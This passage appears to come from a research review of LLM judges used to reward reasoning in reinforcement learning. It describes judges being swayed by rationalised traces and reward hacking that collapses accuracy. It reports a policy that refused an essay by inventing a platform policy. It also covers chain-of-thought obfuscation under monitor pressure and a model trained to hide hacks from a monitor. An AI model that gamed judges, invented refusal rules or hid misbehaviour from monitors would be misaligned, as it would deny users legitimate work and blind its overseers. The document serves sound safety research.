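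The eight open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, were the most easily swayed. Adding a justification reduced their rejection of wrong answers by about 20 percentage points on average. Two proprietary models rejected more wrong answers when given a justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%, but explanations did sway Luna on a second set of questions.

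Weak and strong judges differ in a similar way on text-only questions. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to factual questions were correct, both when they saw its reasoning trace and when they didn't. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. The table converts the paper's figures from percentages of all answers into separate percentages of the wrong answers and the right answers.

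| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: without trace | Wrong answers accepted: with trace | Right answers rejected: without trace | Right answers rejected: with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The trace made the two weaker judges accept far more wrong answers, while Claude rejected most of them but also nearly half of the right ones. Claude may have rejected some right answers because the reasoning was bad. Those rejections would be mistakes in this test, where the judges were asked only about the answer, but a reward for sound reasoning would need them. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces, every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept the answers.

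Weak judges can score well when most of the answers are correct. On GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the traces, because it accepted 99% of the answers.

To separate fluency from factual accuracy, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, into traces. At the start of a trace, these cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4% and Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%. They had much less effect at the end. Making all four opening statements false lowered Qwen3-8B's rate further, to 47.6%, but raised GPT-4o's slightly, to 23.4%. At least for these two judges, the interruption mattered more than whether the statements were true. An irrelevant statement might reasonably suggest that the writer was confused, but it doesn't affect whether the argument after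 it is sound.

The problem extends to judging agents. *Gaming the Judge* found in January 2026 that changing an agent's reasoning text, while keeping its actions the same, could change judges' verdicts on whether it had completed its task.

Judge models may encode more about quality than their verdicts show. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) trained probes to predict experts' ratings of summaries. Probes that used the judges' internal activations agreed with the experts better than a probe that used 13 surface features. This is evidence that judges detect more than style, although assessing a summary is different from checking an argument.

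### Should a judge explain itself first?

Making a judge write out its reasons before giving a verdict may help it get past first impressions, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) supports this for weaker models. Without this step, Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed about as consistent or improved.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used judges with 3 and 20 billion parameters to score medical and scientific answers against rubrics. The judges wrote their critiques either before or after the verdict, and a separate model checked whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than those written before. The later critiques could not have influenced the verdict, so the better match shows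 only that judges are good at justifying a decision they have already made. A critique that supports its verdict is therefore poor evidence that the judge reached the verdict by reasoning.

Policies trained by judges that gave the verdict before the critique also scored highest in 12 of 16 comparisons, though many margins were tiny. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique, which then sways its verdict. The two studies are hard to reconcile because they measured different things, and neither tested judges on rationalised reasoning.

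Better judging did not always produce a better policy either. Training with scores from 0 to 10 produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons with true-or-false verdicts, although the scores were no more accurate overall. They produced fewer ties, so more groups of responses gave the policy something to learn from. Shu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that yes-or-no verdicts worked better than continuous scores. Asking the smaller judge to check every criterion in one call saved time but made it more permissive. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the majority view of three stronger models, rather than with human judgements.

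A judge's explanation can also follow a cue unrelated to the text. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels attached to summaries and found that judges often rationalised in line with misleading labels. The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals.

### What a judge needs

Tu and colleagues argue that checking reasoning takes more ability than checking an answer, because the judge has to verify each step and how the steps connect. On this view, a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to be able to assess the argument for it. A judge should therefore be at least roughly as capable as the policy on the task.

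Judges may accept wrong answers even to questions they can answer correctly. Cai and colleagues included some easy questions that their judges answered correctly 93% of the time. On these questions, explanations written to persuade still reduced the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected from 84% to 77%. In a test with ten judges on the main questions, rejection of wrong answers rose by 13% when judges answered each question themselves before critically reading the proposed answer, though the benefit varied between models.

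Adding more judges is no substitute, because they can share the same mistakes. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges assessed reasoning about European human rights cases. They agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did, but their scores did not track the humans' judgements.

A reference gives the judge something to check against. Mang and colleagues' rubric judge detected false positives better than a judge given only general descriptions of errors, and the written principles in Howe and Carroll's study served a similar purpose. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) gave its judges a chess engine's analysis so they could check claims about a position against a reliable evaluation, but few subjects have a reference that dependable.

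Even a capable judge with a good reference may need evidence from outside the text. Mirtaheri and Belkin gave GPT-5-nano the hint, an explanation of how it worked and the option it favoured, but the model still did worse than their end-of-trace probe at recognising rationalised reasoning. A judge that could rerun the question without the hint could check whether the answer changed.

An agent's behaviour can also supply evidence of rationalised reasoning. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test for data-analysis agents that counts how many more statistical models an agent tries after trying the correct one. Whatever reasons it writes down, an agent with a preferred conclusion should keep searching for longer when the correct result contradicts that conclusion than when it supports it.

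*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics without using a judge. Its test treats the trace as a small program, changes one quantity in the question, and runs the program to predict the new answer. The model then answers the changed question, and the test compares the two results. Looking for false equations has limited value, since 67.1% of the failed traces contained none. In those traces the arithmetic was right, but the model had, for instance, misread the question or chosen the wrong plan.

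The downloads problem shows how this could expose a rationalisation. The honest trace adds 60 downloads for the first month, three times as many for the second, and 70% of the second month's figure for the third. If the first month had 100 downloads, the same steps would give 100 + 300 + 210 = 610. The trace that invented 300 downloads for the third month would give 100 + 300 + 300 = 700. If the model answers 610 without being given a total, the second trace doesn't describe how it solves such problems.

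The test could be validly applied to about 71% of the 1,319 questions. Where it applied and the trace could be read as a program, it rejected 81.4% of the traces that failed because of a wrong plan or a misread question. Passing was weaker evidence, since only 60.6% of the traces that passed were correct, compared with 31.6% of all the traces tested. A model that remembered that 16/64 is 1/4 and then wrote out a valid division would also pass, provided it could divide the numbers in the changed question. Passing would show that the model can use the method in its trace, but not that it used that method to answer the original question.

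## What happens when training against the judge continues?

Even a judge that catches most bad reasoning makes some mistakes, and every extra training step gives the policy another chance to exploit them. RLME's early success on GSM8K came from a short run. Rentschler and Roberts repeated the run with the same 4-billion-parameter model, which again judged its own work by answering only "Is the answer correct?" This time, they kept training long after accuracy had levelled off.

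### Rising reward, falling accuracy

The reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply. When Rentschler and Roberts read the outputs, they found the reasoning had become formulaic and had less and less to do with the problem. Traces often repeated the final answer many times or included empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain why this pattern is so common in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Early in training, the evaluator's score usually rises along with real quality. Strong optimisation then produces outputs unlike those the evaluator was trained on, and superficial signs of quality can dominate the scores it gives them.

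RLME's way of scoring may add to the problem. Suppose all six solutions to a problem are right, so that an answer key would give the policy no training signal. If the judge's probability of "YES" is 0.95 for five of them and 0.99 for one that ends with an emphatic assurance, the emphatic one gets an advantage of +0.034 and the others −0.007. These advantages are tiny, but they favour emphasis on problem after problem. Once most answers are right, confident phrasing may be one of the few remaining differences that the reward can reinforce.

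### A burger order

One of the collapsed model's solutions shows how this affected its reasoning. The task was to work out how much more Danny must spend to get free delivery from a restaurant, which requires an order of at least $18. He has ordered two burgers at $3.20 each, two portions of fries at $1.90 each and two milkshakes at $2.40 each. These cost $15.00 in total, so the correct answer is $3.

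The model first restated the question and ended the restatement with "Answer: 12". It then listed the right prices and quantities but gave their total as $18. With that total, Danny would already qualify and need to spend nothing more, but the model wrote "18 - 18 + 12 = 12" and put 12 in the final box.

A language model writes from left to right, so the working could not have influenced the 12 that came before it. The second 12, in the sum, has no source in the problem and is there only to make the working end at the answer already given. This is post-hoc rationalisation in the literal sense. The model in the downloads problem at least calculated the right total before inventing a figure to match the answer in its prompt, whereas here the model was given no answer and justified its own.

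The judge had no answer key and had to reply in one word, so its reply could only reflect how the solution looked to it, even though the question it was given did not mention style, confidence or reasoning. A solution that gives its answer at the start, works towards the same number and repeats it at the end looks consistent to a reader who doesn't redo the calculation. Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of people filling in questionnaires to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

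They chose this example to illustrate the problem and don't report how many traces resembled it. It is also unclear when the rationalising began. Rationalising shows up in accuracy only once it leads to wrong answers, so the reasoning may have been getting worse for some time before that.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same split between reward and accuracy with a different training method. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K questions, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. Its answers had to follow a format that suppressed written reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge did not become more lenient, so the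 judge's reward probably caused the split.

Zhou also shows that the gap between acceptance and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers, since a judge can't overrate a right answer. When the same model wrote out its reasoning, it began at 84% accuracy and the gap reached only about 9 percentage points. The limit depends on accuracy at the time, so RLME's collapse from above 90% is consistent with it. As accuracy fell during RLME's long run, the share of wrong answers that the judge could accept grew.

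### More judges

If a policy has learned the weaknesses of one judge, adding judges with different weaknesses might help. Rentschler and Roberts tried four judges: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities of "YES".

Averaging the logarithms of the judges' probabilities is a fairly strict way to combine them. If three judges give a solution 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is −1.23, the same as if a single judge had given it 0.29. An ordinary average of the probabilities would be 0.68. A policy therefore gains little from fooling three judges if the fourth gives the solution a very low probability.

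The reward curve was smoother with four judges, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy learned templates that most of the judges endorsed, even though the solutions were wrong.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. This explains both results. Averaging four judges with independent noise halves the typical size of the noise, which smooths the curve, but it does not reduce a bias that all four share.

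Zhou measured how much judges have in common by training a policy against its own verdicts, then giving the policy's wrong answers to judges that had not been used in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
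| Panel of three model families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The policy was never trained against the Llama or Gemma judges, yet its errors became more convincing to both. Extra polish or padding doesn't seem to explain this, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter after training than before. Training directly against the strict panel did not solve the problem either.

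A better way of combining judges can still improve training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions using rubrics and found that a plain average of several judges did no better than the best single judge. When they gave more weight to confident judges and discarded responses on which the judges strongly disagreed, the trained model outperformed those trained with any single judge. But discarding disagreements does not remove answers that every judge wrongly scores highly.

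In Zhou's study, the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, even though it could see the policy's answer. Simply telling it to recalculate the answer hardly helped, and it still accepted 72%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it happens to make the same mistake. When Zhou used the commit-first procedure as the training reward, the judge kept rejecting wrong answers.

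This requires a judge that can solve the problem, and it checks only the final answer, so a rationalisation that reaches the right number would still pass.

### A few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts had more success when they gave the judge a small number of correct answers. For 10% of the training problems, they put the correct answer in the judge's prompt before asking whether the solution was correct. They did not change the policy's prompt. Accuracy then stayed stable throughout the long run. When they provided answers for only 1% of problems, it declined slightly.

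They suggest that the labelled problems anchor the judge's notion of correctness. But the training update acts on the policy's solution, not the judge's reply, so the judge could learn from it only through the parameters it shares with the policy. A more direct explanation is that bluffing earns less reward. The policy has no information about which problems are labelled, so if it bluffs habitually, a judge with the correct answer will grade some of its bluffs.

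As an invented example, suppose the reward is the natural log of the judge's score. Without a label, the judge gives an honest correct solution 0.95 and an emphatic wrong one 0.99, so the wrong one earns 0.04 more reward. With the label, the judge gives the correct solution 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01, so the wrong solution earns 4.6 less.

| Share of problems with a label | Average gain from bluffing |
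|---|---|
| None | +0.041 |
| 1% | −0.005 |
| 10% | −0.422 |

With 1% of problems labelled, bluffing roughly breaks even, which would fit the slight decline. Bluffing gains so little largely because the logarithm makes the penalty for a confident "NO" large. If the rewards were the raw probabilities, bluffing would still gain about 0.03 with 1% of problems labelled.

Results from training with a faulty answer key also suggest that a model can improve when only a minority of its rewards are trustworthy. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced some correct answers in the key with the model's most common wrong answer. Small Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the key corrupted, but Llama models got worse at 50%.

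A few labels may keep accuracy from collapsing without making the reasoning any sounder. As in the experiment with supplied answers, a judge that can see the correct answer rewards right answers however the model reached them. Rentschler and Roberts report only accuracy for these runs, so their results don't show whether the reasoning improved.

Another option is early stopping, which means ending the run before accuracy falls. This avoids the collapse but leaves the weakness in place, and a developer needs labelled problems to know when to stop. Some of those labels could be given to the judge instead.

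### Which mistake comes first?

A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a way to predict which one it will exploit first. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of the two rates the pattern's exposure:

exposure = (how often the policy produces the pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it)

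Multiplying this by the number of responses per update, 256 in their experiments, gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per update. They studied 14 kinds of response that contain no mathematical work but judges sometimes mark as correct. The table shows two of their runs, with exposure in rewards per update.

| Run | Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Exploited first? |
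|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The judge's error rate alone would have suggested pattern B in run 1, and the policy's habits alone would have suggested pattern C in run 2.

The main experiment used seven judges to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy across 36 runs. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in each the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted that pattern correctly in 6 of the 12, and the policy's rate alone in 2. Exposure also predicted timing: a pattern with twice the exposure took off in about half as many steps.

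A judge's accuracy on normal answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. Fine-tuning one judge raised this accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9% but also made the judge more willing to accept some of the empty patterns. As a result, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the original in only one of three.

When Lyu and colleagues automatically rejected the pattern that had spread in an earlier run, another spread instead. The block delayed exploitation of the judge by only 10 to 20 steps.

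All of the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved about 17% of the time, and none on easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time. The judges were no more gullible on hard problems, but each undeserved reward counted for more. With groups of eight and the usual normalisation, an accepted response has the advantage

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

where *q* is the share of the group that the judge accepts. At an acceptance rate of 20%, typical of the hard problems, the advantage is 1.87. At 64%, typical of the easy ones, it is 0.70. There is also less to gain on easy problems because a pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. An empty response that passes 60% of the time is a good bet when honest attempts pass 20% of the time and a poor one when they pass 64% of the time.

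RLME's collapse on easy school arithmetic seems to contradict this. The results may differ because the judges in this study answered only yes or no, so they could not rank the most emphatic of several accepted responses above the others, as RLME's probabilities can. RLME's collapse also came late in an extended run, while the runs in this study ended after 300 steps.

Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns, and three runs with an ordinary policy showed no exploitation, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy to produce the patterns. In most runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained a pattern, though exposure also predicted correctly in all six runs where the share was under 4%.

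The study's judges compared the policy's answer with a reference answer, so the study doesn't directly concern rationalised reasoning. Applying its formula to rationalisation is an inference, but the implications are worrying. Rationalised traces, unlike empty responses, are not rare in an ordinary policy's output, and weak judges often accept a wrong answer that comes with a plausible explanation. If 5% of a policy's responses were rationalisations of wrong answers and the judge accepted 60% of those, a batch of 256 responses would contain nearly eight undeserved rewards. In the main experiment, no pattern with fewer than 1.92 undeserved rewards per batch took over.

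That threshold may not apply to rationalisations, because they vary in wording and content. Rewarding one may encourage the next less than repeatedly rewarding the same empty string would. Fixed phrases such as RLME's empty assurances are closer to the patterns in the study. A developer could estimate both rates before training by using planted hints to find rationalised traces in the policy's output and checking how many the judge accepts.

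### Judges that reason first

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the study from Meta and Yale, shows how judges with and without reasoning hold up in a long training run. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge to rate the policies. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then used those judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general requests that have no checkable answer.

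When the judge did not reason, policies earned nearly perfect scores from it while the gold standard's ratings fell, as in RLME. This happened with judges of every size up to 14 billion parameters, and a larger judge only delayed the decline. Giving the judge rubrics written by the gold standard did not prevent it, and neither did penalising the policy for moving too far from its starting point.

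With judges that reasoned first, the gold standard's ratings of the policies kept rising. The judges' performance on a fixed test would not have predicted this. On that test, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the gold standard rated policies trained against the larger judge much lower.

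The policies seem to have learned to fool the gold standard late in training. Its ratings rose slowly for most of the run, then began to climb fast somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps. The researchers read over 100 outputs from one of the policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same trick throughout. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, for example, the model refused, claiming that platform policy prohibited writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, added a note saying the response had "correctly refused the task", and made up a policy banning exactly what the user had asked for.

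This too is a kind of rationalisation, since the policy invented a rule to justify an unhelpful answer. The tactic fooled the gold-standard judge even after the researchers rewrote the judging instructions to warn against it. It also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, where the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% for creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%.

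The reasoning judges had been trained on the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reasoning judges trained only on the scores led to the same decline as judges without reasoning. One possible explanation is that a judge trained to copy the gold standard's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so the same outputs fool both. If so, the policy may have earned its high ratings by exploiting those shared weaknesses, and the ratings are weak evidence that reasoning makes a judge harder to fool.

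### Sound working, unrelated answer

A reward can also disconnect a model's answer from its reasoning without making the reasoning worse. Rahman and colleagues trained models with a majority vote instead of a judge. Each model attempted each problem 16 times, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common one.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to different problems. In one, it had to find how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water to reach a certain concentration. It correctly calculated 0.2 moles × 342 g per mole = 68.4 g, then put 0 in the final box. In another, it had to find the top speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed. It derived the right formula, τ₀/*k*, and again answered 0. Both attempts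 earned the full reward because all the other attempts also answered 0.

In the burger problem, the model changed its working to fit the answer. Here it left the working unchanged and gave an answer that didn't follow from it, probably because the two rewards depend on different things. RLME's judge reads the whole solution, so the policy can earn more reward by making its working more convincing. A vote counts only the final answers, so the policy can earn more by making them all the same, and it gets no reward for changing the steps before them. A judge prompted to check whether the reasoning supports the answer should easily catch the sucrose solution, where the working gives 68.4 but the final answer is 0.

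Some models did not collapse under majority voting. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra mathematical training improved on mathematics and science. Llama-3.2-3B failed at first, but it improved on mathematics when Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned it on written reasoning before reinforcement learning, and it improved most when they had also trained it on a large amount of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on finished solutions without the reasoning did not help. The models that avoided collapse tended to be those whose traces already supported their answers before reinforcement learning.

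## Does scoring the chain of thought make it less informative?

Developers also read reasoning traces to detect misbehaviour, separately from any reward. While a model works on a task, a monitor like the one Xiong and colleagues used can search its trace for signs such as a plan to cheat on a test. A model is monitorable to the extent that this search succeeds. If training rewards traces that a judge scores highly, the policy may learn to leave out whatever lowers the score, including the evidence a monitor needs.

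OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain that an ungraded trace can be so informative because an outcome reward shapes it only through its contribution to the answer. The trace can therefore contain things that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in its output. For example, models have written "Let's hack" in their traces when they were about to exploit a faulty test.

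Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model puts its thinking into words. It has to when a problem needs a long enough chain of steps, because the trace is its only working memory for them. On other problems it doesn't need to but tends to anyway. Grading seems more likely to weaken this tendency than to stop the model from writing what it needs. A policy must still write down an intermediate total that it needs to finish a calculation, but it can hack just as well without writing "Let's hack".

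A monitorable trace need not be a complete account of how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores traces on whether a person can follow them and whether they contain all the reasoning the answer needed, and treats faithfulness separately. A well-written rationalisation could therefore score well on both.

### Penalising admissions

The best-known evidence for the objection comes from Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and it often wrote in its reasoning traces that it was going to cheat. When they penalised traces that showed this intention, the model mentioned cheating much less but kept cheating.

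Google has since reported a similar result. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the reward could depend on the model's thoughts. Over the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words in the traces became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the trace never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward could not depend on the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the reward's access to the thoughts probably caused the decline in mentions.

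By these figures, if the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, the number mentioned in the traces would fall from about 89 to 80. A developer who monitored hacking by counting only those mentions would conclude that it had fallen by a tenth, when it had risen by a quarter.

In an extreme case, a monitor may miss almost all of a model's hacks. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning traces. They picked a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this, and a monitor caught 1.4% of its hacks. Because they chose that version for its concealment, the figure shows what is possible rather than typical.

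A reward can also make traces less informative without penalising the model for admitting anything. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with a penalty for long reasoning and had another model rate its traces on a 0-to-4 scale that combined readability and completeness. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the average rating fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48, over 200 training steps. The model had stopped writing out some of its reasoning steps, although it had no reason to hide anything.

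### From admissions to arguments

Rewarding a model based on the question "Is the reasoning logically consistent?" can discourage candour, because a truthful account of how the model reached its answer is sometimes a poor argument. This can happen even though the question does not test for bad intentions.

Suppose a policy has memorised the answer to the rubric problem about *x* and *y* and makes two attempts. One trace includes a statement that the answer is recalled from a competition, and the other is a correct three-step derivation that played no part in producing the answer. The judge might give "YES" a probability of 0.2 for the first and 0.9 for the second. With RLME's logarithmic reward and a group of these two traces, the candid trace gets an advantage of −0.75 and the derivation gets +0.75. Within a group, rewarding one trace for arguing well has the same effect as penalising the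 other for not arguing, so the reward penalises candour here even though nobody intended it to.

The downloads problem is another case, because the policy wrote in its trace that 540 came from the prompt. If a judge marks such a trace down, the policy can raise its score either by no longer adjusting its arithmetic to reach 540 or by leaving out where 540 came from.

Which of these happens probably depends on whether the hidden behaviour is still rewarded. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, cheating still passed the tests and got the reward, so the policy got the most reward by cheating without mentioning it in its chain of thought. When Rentschler and Roberts rewarded logic alone, matching the supplied answer brought no reward in itself, and the policy mostly stopped doing it. The risk should therefore be greatest when a developer adds a judge's score to an answer key and the policy can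 get answers without deriving them. The policy would then still be rewarded for a recalled answer, and would get additional reward for writing a derivation to go with it.

A judge that scores arguments may do less damage. A policy can drop an admission without changing anything else, but on a hard problem it may be unable to write a better argument without reasoning better. Mang and colleagues' rubric-trained policy solved more problems, which it could not have done just by leaving out admissions.

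The evidence on penalised admissions shows that a reward on the trace can make what a model writes differ from what it does, but not how often a reward for good arguments has this effect. A direct test would compare a policy trained with a judge of logic to one trained without it, using questions with planted hints. If the judged policy wrote sounder traces but mentioned the hints less often, the judge would have improved its arguments while making its traces less informative about how it reached its answers.

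### Grading by accident

Some leading developers have graded reasoning traces by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of the judges in its reinforcement learning could see the policy's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment of OpenAI's analysis, reports that this happened in 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to detect such exposure automatically.

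The exposure was larger at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that it affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and describes this as at least the second independent incident at the company. The figure is the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

To check whether scoring the chain of thought had made it less informative, OpenAI compared the rewards from graders that could see the reasoning with those from graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference. It also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

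Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is that training could suppress rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its monitorability score, which measures more ordinary behaviour. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed concerning statements of some kind at roughly 3%.

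At the quoted rates, the grader would have marked down 15 attempts in every million. The review gives 150, apparently because of a multiplication error, and then argues that even this small fraction of OpenAI's training could exceed the amount in almost any published experiment on the subject. The correct figure makes that less likely, but outsiders can't settle it because the scale of OpenAI's training is secret. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the traces sounded, did not change substantially. Rare admissions could be more sensitive to this pressure than those properties.

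This evidence offers little reassurance about judge rewards. OpenAI's graders saw the reasoning by accident, in a small fraction of attempts, and seem to have made little use of it. With a reasoning reward, the judge scores the trace itself, usually on every attempt. Google's small run is the closer comparison, and its traces became less informative.

### Whether to grade at all

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) restates the company's commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Korbak and colleagues are less strict. They warn that rewarding a trace for being short, valid, well styled or inoffensive might make it a less accurate record, but they also think that supervising the reasoning could make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to check.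 They write that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large improvement in alignment.

Others have trained models to write reasoning that people can check. An early example is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024), which trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school-level word problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover was rewarded for solutions that the verifier accepted, but they had to be correct when it played a "helpful" role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the process repeated.

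As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training for correctness alone had made solutions harder for people to check. Making the solutions clearer reduced accuracy somewhat. The sneaky prover is also a warning, since it shows that a model can learn from a small verifier how to mislead people who never took part in its training.

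These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of the text. Kirchner and colleagues wanted an argument that a reader could verify, and for that purpose it hardly matters how the prover found it. Korbak and colleagues want evidence of what the model is doing, even if the text is badly argued. In 2024 a model's written steps usually had to serve both purposes. Reasoning models now write a long private trace and then a separate answer, so a developer can ask for a checkable argument in the answer and leave the trace unscored.

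### Scoring the solution instead

Under this arrangement, the policy reasons in a private trace and then writes a solution, and the judge sees only the solution. The judge for DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, scored finished proofs. Such a judge can assess soundness as well as before, since the solution has to contain every step of the argument. Training still changes the private trace, because traces that lead to high-scoring solutions become more likely, but making the trace look good does not directly increase the reward.

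The private trace can then help to expose rationalisation. If a model recalls that 16/64 is 1/4, it might write this in its private trace and add that it now needs some working to show. The solution would contain only the division by 16. A monitor that read both could detect that the argument came after the answer. If the judge had scored the private trace too, training could have rewarded the policy for putting the division there as well.

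Training pressure on the solution can still affect the trace. The same parameters produce both texts, so a habit learned in one may appear in the other. Korbak and colleagues say this could happen when a developer trains final outputs to look good, and Redwood Research's reviewer states that researchers have observed it. The reviewer thinks it may matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading did, and warns campaigners and company staff against focusing only on direct grading. Yan and Hewitt's experiments support that warning, since their models' traces became misleading even though no judge scored any text.

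Korbak and colleagues identify some less obvious ways that traces could become less informative. If people can see the traces when they rate a model's answers, the ratings may reflect the traces, and a reward model trained on those ratings may learn the same preference. If developers use a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks, then over several training runs the hacks that survive will tend to be the ones that don't appear in the traces. Showing traces to the public could also create legal or reputational pressure to make them look safe. Fine-tuning is another route, because OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a model could inherit uninformative reasoning from a predecessor.

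### Traces that nobody grades

A chain of thought may become less informative even if no judge scores it. The model might learn to reshape its reasoning at will, or stop needing to write it down.

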